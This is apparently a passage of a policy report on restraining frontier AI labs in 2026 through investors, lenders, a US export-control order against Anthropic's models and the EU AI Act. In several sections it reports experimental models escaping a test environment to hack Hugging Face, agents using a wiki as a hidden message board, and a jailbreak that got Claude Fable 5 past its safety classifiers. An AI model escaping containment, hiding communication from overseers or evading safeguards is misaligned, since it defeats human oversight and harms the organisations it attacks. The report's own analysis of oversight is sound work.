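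A harder test came in July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee oversees both development and release, but the strongest power the states gave it in writing is to halt a release, and these models had not been released. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to step in during testing, which the states' conditions cover much more vaguely.

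Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company, and accuses them of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified.

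The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. Neither attorney general appears to have gone to court to enforce the 2025 conditions themselves. Eight other states, which had no part in the restructuring, sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. Geo TV's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that, among other things, they want to restrict OpenAI's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court granted that, consumer law would give these states more say over OpenAI's research than the restructuring gave Delaware and California. No court has yet found the allegations to be true.

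### Raising money in a falling market

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value on 5 November. OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to $15–20 billion and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It also put off its stock market listing, which Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called "ill-advised" in September, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

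Anthropic went ahead with its own initial public offering. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its announced range, and sold 980 million instead of the planned 825 million. The $81.3 billion offering was the largest ever. Six suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The stock closed 17% above the offer price on its first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

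The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's recent figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Anthropic's figures come from The Tech Portal and, for the May round, The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest private round of 2026 | $122 billion (March) | $65 billion (May) |
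| Raised in November | $15 billion | $107.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion, before stock-based pay | $0.6 billion |

The lower valuation made little difference to OpenAI. Selling $15 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation gives new investors 1.2% of the company, compared with 1.1% at $1.4 trillion. The smaller amount of money matters more, but not urgently, because the March round alone would cover almost three years of losses at the present rate if the operating loss is a fair guide to the cash OpenAI uses.

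Suppose OpenAI had no reserves and nobody would give it another dollar. Its revenue covers slightly less than half of its costs, so it would have to cut spending roughly in half. If its compute fell by the same proportion, the delay formula from the first section gives a setback of about three months. After that, its growth would depend on revenue from customers. Revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, and a year at that pace would multiply it by five, as fast as compute for the largest training runs has grown. Few companies sustain that pace for long, but an investor boycott would have less effect each year it continued. Anthropic already comes close to covering its operating costs.

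A general loss of investor confidence would slow AI progress much more. If AI budgets stopped growing, a hundredfold gain in effective compute would take twice as long, by the earlier calculation. This is a larger effect than any estimated above for a Texas pause. But nobody controls a market fall, and it could end suddenly. It would also take money from medical models and safety research as readily as from the systems that worry people most.

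### Lenders draw back from the weakest borrowers

Banks tightened their terms in November. Some that had been eager to finance AI projects a few weeks earlier became reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reported that sales of securities backed by American data centers over three months were about 20% lower than a year earlier. The interest margin over government bonds on a common type of these securities rose from 1.95 percentage points in the first quarter to 2.57.

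The companies that run the biggest clouds were hardly affected. They had issued $296 billion in bonds during 2026, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had expected for the full year, and the spreads on their ten-year bonds had widened by only half a percentage point. CoreWeave was hit much harder. Some of its bonds fell so far in October that they yielded about 15%, according to *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay* in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. Nebius, another firm that rents out AI chips, failed to carry out a planned bond issue in September. A month later it borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup instead, secured against its assets.

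The Malaysian site in the previous section cost $38 million per megawatt, including chips. If its owner borrowed the whole amount, each extra percentage point of interest would at first add $380,000 per megawatt a year, or 5% of the $7.6 million yearly cost of the site and its chips. A company that paid 15% where a stronger one paid 7% would pay an extra $3 million per megawatt a year, raising the yearly cost by 40%. Tighter credit can therefore push a financially weak builder out of the market, but a lab can rent from a stronger one. Lenders choose between borrowers by their ability to repay, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

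### Has anyone withheld money over safety?

No large investor is publicly known to have refused a frontier lab money for a safety reason. The investors who gave OpenAI less than it wanted were worried about valuations and the cost of infrastructure. Whether or not OpenAI's board was right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, investors used their influence against the body that was supposed to restrain the company. The board said Altman had not been consistently candid. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days.

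Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees $330 billion of pension money, came closest to a refusal. In October 2026 he asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety and security, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. Anthropic listed about a month later. Levine had almost no money to withhold, because the funds' exposure to the company was only about $7 million. After the listing they would have to hold more, because they track an index that Anthropic was due to join. Index funds buy a company's shares whatever their managers think of it, so the growth of index investing weakens this lever further.

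Shareholders who object after buying can't do much either. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. This protects the company from investors who want it to speed up or slow down. After the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

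Whether he can keep that promise depends partly on money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on its purchases and leases within twelve months, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales should bring that to about $237 billion. With no revenue, it could cover more than three years of such payments if they didn't grow and it had no other costs. Raising so much money has therefore made a short pause easier to afford. A long pause would be harder to afford because Anthropic has committed about $895 billion in total.

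### American rules on investing in Chinese AI

Governments can also restrict investment directly. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from knowingly making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for systems trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Investors must notify the Treasury about most deals involving systems above 10²³ operations. The rule also bans investment in systems meant for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, regardless of training compute. Publicly traded shares are largely exempt. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to write new regulations.

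This rule, unlike a nervous bank, picks out AI systems by their size and purpose. But it has little effect on the pace of Chinese AI if Chinese labs aren't short of money. DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October 2026, according to Nairametrics, and China's central bank is encouraging more credit for AI companies. Chinese labs' huge orders for Nvidia's weaker graphics cards suggest that they are short of good chips. American investors also bring contacts, advice and credibility, which are harder to replace than money, and the rule was partly meant to keep those from Chinese companies.

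A ban on funding is also easier to avoid than a ban on chips, because money from Abu Dhabi is as useful to a lab as money from New York. To slow a Chinese lab by restricting investment alone, Washington would need other wealthy countries to adopt similar rules, and even then China's own banks and technology companies could fund it.

### Could a few banks set common terms?

The case for finance as a lever is stronger for debt than for equity, because a lender can set conditions when it signs a loan, check them before paying out each instalment, and revisit them when the borrower refinances. Only a few banks can arrange the largest deals. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, for example, helped run Anthropic's offering. If all the banks that can arrange such deals required independent safety tests or outside auditors, a lab that refused would have trouble finding another bank large enough. Banks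 made a similar agreement in 2003, when ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards for financing projects such as dams and pipelines. More than a hundred institutions later joined.

Insurers could play a similar role. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that in a typical deal a bank passes 20% to 50% of a loan's risk to insurers and pays them 50% to 70% of what it expects to earn on that portion. An insurer taking on that much risk could ask how a lab contains its experimental models, as it would ask a factory about fire safety.

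Lenders want repayment, and a lab that holds back a model earns less. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could raise the risk of default, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends on use. A bank that read this might well write loan terms that discourage a pause. Lenders would have more reason to insist on caution if accidents were expensive. If California made OpenAI surrender profits over the Hugging Face attack, every bank lending to a lab would have to consider the risk of a similar penalty.

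Common terms would also have to withstand political opposition. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with climate targets, lost the largest American banks around the start of 2025 under political pressure and closed later that year. A similar alliance for AI would face similar pressure while the White House wants faster building. It would also constrain CoreWeave and OpenAI far more than Alphabet or Microsoft, which could pay for their own data centers without accepting the common terms.

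## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

Investors and lenders can restrain a lab only when it needs their money. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to take two of Anthropic's finished AI models away from their users within hours, even though Anthropic had money and no published rule required a licence for the models. Until then, export-control law had affected AI almost entirely through chips.

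### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that might help a cyberattack.

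Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls.

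Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

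The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). There were more than 100 of these partners, all American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted all the controls.

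### What Washington said and what Anthropic replied

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order, so the government's case comes from what officials told reporters and posted online. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort". An official also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, though the source for this is We Got This Covered, an entertainment site.

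Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a different worry, that people in China had gained access to Mythos. Semafor couldn't establish which organisation was involved or how it got access.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, said that the company had received only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Anthropic also told reporters that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

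Anthropic later published the results of its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration code.

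If those tests are right, attackers could still do everything Amazon had demonstrated after Fable 5 went offline. But officials may have been worried about what else the jailbreak could unlock, since Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards. The dispute therefore depends on whether Amazon's method could reach those stronger abilities. Anthropic says it couldn't, and says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Sacks's comments suggest he thought it could. Outsiders would need Amazon's full report to decide, which doesn't appear to be public.

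Most of the independent experts who commented thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, questioned the government's description of the vulnerability, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. A group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without really reducing risk. The law firm Steptoe quotes this letter and Democratic senator Mark Kelly, who agreed with the administration and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

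An order based on nationality was also an odd response to a jailbreak, because American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. *American Government Takes Down Claude*, by thezvi, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who was baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain.

Some people suspected the order was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration said the two matters were unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked them. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities.

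On the other hand, The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quoted an American official saying a fix for the jailbreak could end the stand-off. Anthropic produced a fix and the stand-off ended, which supports the government's account. Both motives may have played a part.

### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can send privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without advance notice or public comment. BIS had often sent these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* describes the method as familiar but its breadth as unprecedented, since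 this letter covered every foreigner in the world.

US export law covers some transfers of technology inside the United States, known as "deemed exports". If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic can therefore need a licence to share such technology with an engineer from India in its San Francisco office, just as it does to send it to a customer in Delhi.

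This covers ordinary users of Fable 5 only if the model is controlled technology and letting someone use it counts as releasing it. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes both claims as new. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might help military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to require a licence for every foreigner.

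The claim about release is the weaker of the two. A user gets answers from the model but never receives its weights (the trained numbers that make it work) or its source code. BIS had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change that.

Commerce could argue that a rival can copy much of a model through distillation, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

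Rozenshtein, a law professor, also considers the theory that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. And Lutnick's letter was about the models, not particular answers.

Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. It could apply for a licence, and the letter explained how. The law Commerce relied on, the Export Control Reform Act, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, which probably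 left that question unanswered.

### What the government got

Anthropic made several changes and promises before or as the controls ended:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
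- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide a significant amount of compute for government testing.
- It will help write a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The classifier may have been the least useful of these. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the classifier mainly inconvenienced programmers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

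Anthropic's promises could matter more, although some extend testing that it had already done with the government for nearly two years. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists only three broad commitments, and the government hasn't published their detailed terms. Spencer Fane points out that the government reserved the right in the letter to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter doesn't define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

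Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. If the government adopted a scale like this, developers would know in advance what might get a model withdrawn.

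### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. He had been due to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Federal Register published the signed text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

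The order told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find and patch software vulnerabilities.

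Spencer Fane sees a conflict between the June letter and the order, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer means only that the section containing it doesn't authorise such a requirement, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore demand a licence under export law without violating the order.

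Still, the letter put pressure on developers to accept the order's voluntary review, because after 12 June any developer that declined had to consider what else Commerce might do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had already noted that the order, though voluntary in form, set up a substantial structure for government review before release. Anthropic's promises on early access and information sharing closely resemble what the order invited every developer to offer.

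At the government's request, OpenAI at first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers. Mayer Brown reports that the developer, evidently OpenAI, called this a "short-term step" towards wider release. The threat of another letter may therefore have affected more releases than the order against Anthropic did. But cooperating with the government did not guarantee that a model would stay available. Anthropic had let officials test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and believed it had their approval, but the order still took the model offline three days after launch.

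### Control of release and control of training

No other case so far worked as quickly or as precisely. Fable 5 ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so a single company could switch it off worldwide in an evening. In Memphis, by contrast, xAI ran its turbines for most of a year before it got a permit. The Commerce order also covered two specific models but not Opus 4.8. Refusing a data center electricity can't target individual models in this way.

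The order had very little effect on AI development, though. Anthropic kept its chips and the models' weights, and nothing in the letter stopped it from training a successor. Even a halt to all its research for the full 18 days would have delayed it by no more than that. The closest thing to a limit on research was that Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't use the two models for the first two weeks.

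Blocking a release protects people from outsiders who would misuse the model. It does little to limit how a company uses a model internally or what the model does during testing, as when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face a month later.

Control over releases could indirectly affect training by reducing labs' funding. A lab that can't sell its newest models earns less, and investors who expect the government to block releases will pay less for its shares. Eighteen days were too short for this to matter much to Anthropic. Its customers could still use its older models, and its record share offering went ahead in November. If the government blocked every new model for a year, OpenAI, which spends about twice what it earns, would probably have to cut its research.

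Blocking foreign access can also slow foreign rivals, because they need to query a model to distill it. For that purpose, the government would want to keep the restriction in place and apply it to every leading American lab, since a Chinese company that loses access to Claude can query ChatGPT instead.

Export law might affect training more directly if the Commerce Department applied it to model weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the best legal fit for these controls, because weights are the technology itself and employees who work with them receive it. A licence requirement for weights would stop staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from working on the most advanced models. This would slow American labs that rely on foreign researchers, and some of those researchers might move to labs abroad. Rozenshtein notes that the requirement could also exclude some of the people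 needed to fix the problem that worried the government. A lab with enough US citizens and permanent residents could keep training without a licence.

Commerce restricted ordinary use of the model, where its legal case was weakest. Its case would be strongest for restricting access to model weights, and doing that could also slow research more.

The order was a weak restraint mainly because it depended on a few officials' judgement. With no published criteria, a developer can't tell which safety work would keep its model online, and has some reason to build good relations with the White House instead. The same discretion made the order easy to drop. The administration also wants American AI to lead the world, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the industry. Amodei had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but on the basis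 of independent assessments and with protection against political favouritism. A law like that would take longer to use than the letter that imposed this order, but officials would find it harder to drop a ban after 18 days, as they did here.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic had kept the weights to itself. If Anthropic had published them, people around the world would have had their own copies, and no company could have switched them off. The rules also exempt software that its makers have already distributed widely, an exception the Harvard Law Review connects with free speech. Commerce might be able to order an American company not to publish a model's weights, but it would have to act before the release and would face a strong constitutional challenge.

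The US government has even less control over foreign models. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese lab that generally publishes its models' weights, and according to Anthropic's evidence it could do everything that Amazon had shown Fable 5 doing. A US export order does not obviously apply to it. A 2019 executive order lets the government restrict imports of technology from foreign adversaries, so officials might be able to bar American businesses from using a Chinese model. But people in other countries could still use the model, as could a criminal who had already downloaded it.

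The Chinese government has begun to claim such a power. On 16 October 2026 it proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, some of which cover AI models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Fourteen would be banned from export outright and 26 would require a licence. The list is a draft, but companies already have to register exports of anything on it. According to the article, it is unclear what would count as exporting a model, a question that Lutnick's letter also raised. If the Chinese government decided that publishing weights counts, it could restrict the open models that the US government can't control.

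### No second order by December

As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have used this power on another model. "Is informed" letters are private, so a developer could have received one and complied without saying so publicly, but a shutdown on the scale of Fable 5's would be hard to hide.

Commerce's November rule on rented compute, like the June letter, treats remote use as something export law can control. The rule covers chips and servers, not models, but BIS again kept the option of imposing a licence requirement by informing a company directly, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, so American export law has no published threshold for models. Developers planning a release have only the June precedent, whose terms are undisclosed, to guide them.

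## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union can also take an AI model off the market, but it has published its terms in advance in the AI Act, which became law in August 2024. Developers may sell a model in the EU's 27 countries without applying for a licence, as long as they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can step in if they don't. The same duties apply to American, Chinese and European companies that offer models there.

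### Which models the Act covers

Under the Act, models like Claude and GPT are general-purpose AI models because they can competently do a wide range of tasks. In its guidelines, the Commission looks for at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). One server with eight H100s could do that much computation in about a year. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

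The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk. *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in this category. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Publishing the model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

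A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the category. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. A panel of independent experts can vote by majority to prompt the Commission to do this, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

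A company that meets these duties to document, test and secure its models may train them with as much compute as it can afford.

### The code of practice

The Act gives few details on how to test a model or how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it must write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If a model's risk exceeds the developer's own limit, the developer must reduce it before going ahead.

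Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more requests for information.

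Developers set their own limits under the code, so a signatory can keep all its commitments and still release a model that outsiders consider too dangerous.

### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, but so far it has publicly used only the mildest of its enforcement powers.

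| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request documents and information | 91 | Requests in August, and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
| Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | 92 | None |
| Require a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine the developer | 101 | None |

The European Commission describes informal compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice". Before it orders a developer to act, it can hold a formal dialogue and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Companies can reply to preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, under rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

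The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* also applies the 3% maximum to failure to provide information.

A fine of 3% of a year's revenue is about eleven days' worth. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion in every quarter of a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which is less than 1% of the cash it should have after its share sales. The limit also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue because it is based on the previous year.

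Losing access to the European market would probably cost a developer much more than the maximum fine. A lab that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose almost seven times that amount in a year. The effect on research would still be small. If OpenAI cut its spending by the amount it lost, and its compute fell in proportion, the delay formula gives a setback of about two weeks. For Anthropic, whose revenue covers nearly all its costs, the setback would be about a month.

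### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that was a Saturday. In one set of requests, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

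It isn't entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company can ignore a simple request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. For models, however, the Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request. All the companies answered, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, so nobody has had to settle the question.

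The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

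The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed a report about it. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, and notes that the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

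### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The Commission may have no authority over the incidents that worry it most. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think this exemption puts the summer's incidents outside the Act. But a Commission official argued in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

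The official's reading seems reasonable for a model that attacks a company in Europe, but it would not cover a model that stays inside the lab. A developer that used a very capable model only for its own research might never come under the Act's safety duties for it. This exemption will matter more if AI systems take over more AI research.

The AI Office is also small. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

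The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that fines will take a long time. The platforms' main duties under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but it didn't issue its first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025. On a similar timetable, the first fine against an AI developer would come around the end of 2028, probably over a model the developer had long since replaced. The Commission could restrict a model sooner, but it has never tried to. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic took effect in an evening.

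### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but they often learn what a model can do only after training it. Regulating by capability would make more sense, but a compute threshold lets a regulator know which models to watch before they exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes this argument. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also spares most small companies, since reaching it would take about 750 H100s running for a year.

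Better algorithms weaken the threshold, because each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP about eight months after its release, and by December 2026 would need only a thirtieth of the threshold. If it falls 6× a year, the developer would by then need less than even the 10²³ FLOP mark for general-purpose models.

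Distillation further lowers the compute needed. The Act's preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the data can take far less compute than training the larger model that produces it. Months before the duties began, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named distillation, efficiency and reinforcement learning as problems for the threshold.

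A different problem is that heavy use of inference adds nothing to a model's training compute. After training, a model can often do better by working longer on each task, and a developer can run hundreds of copies together. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 700 agents.

Developers also report their own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check them. In November several campaign groups urged EU leaders to build one, according to Uuk.

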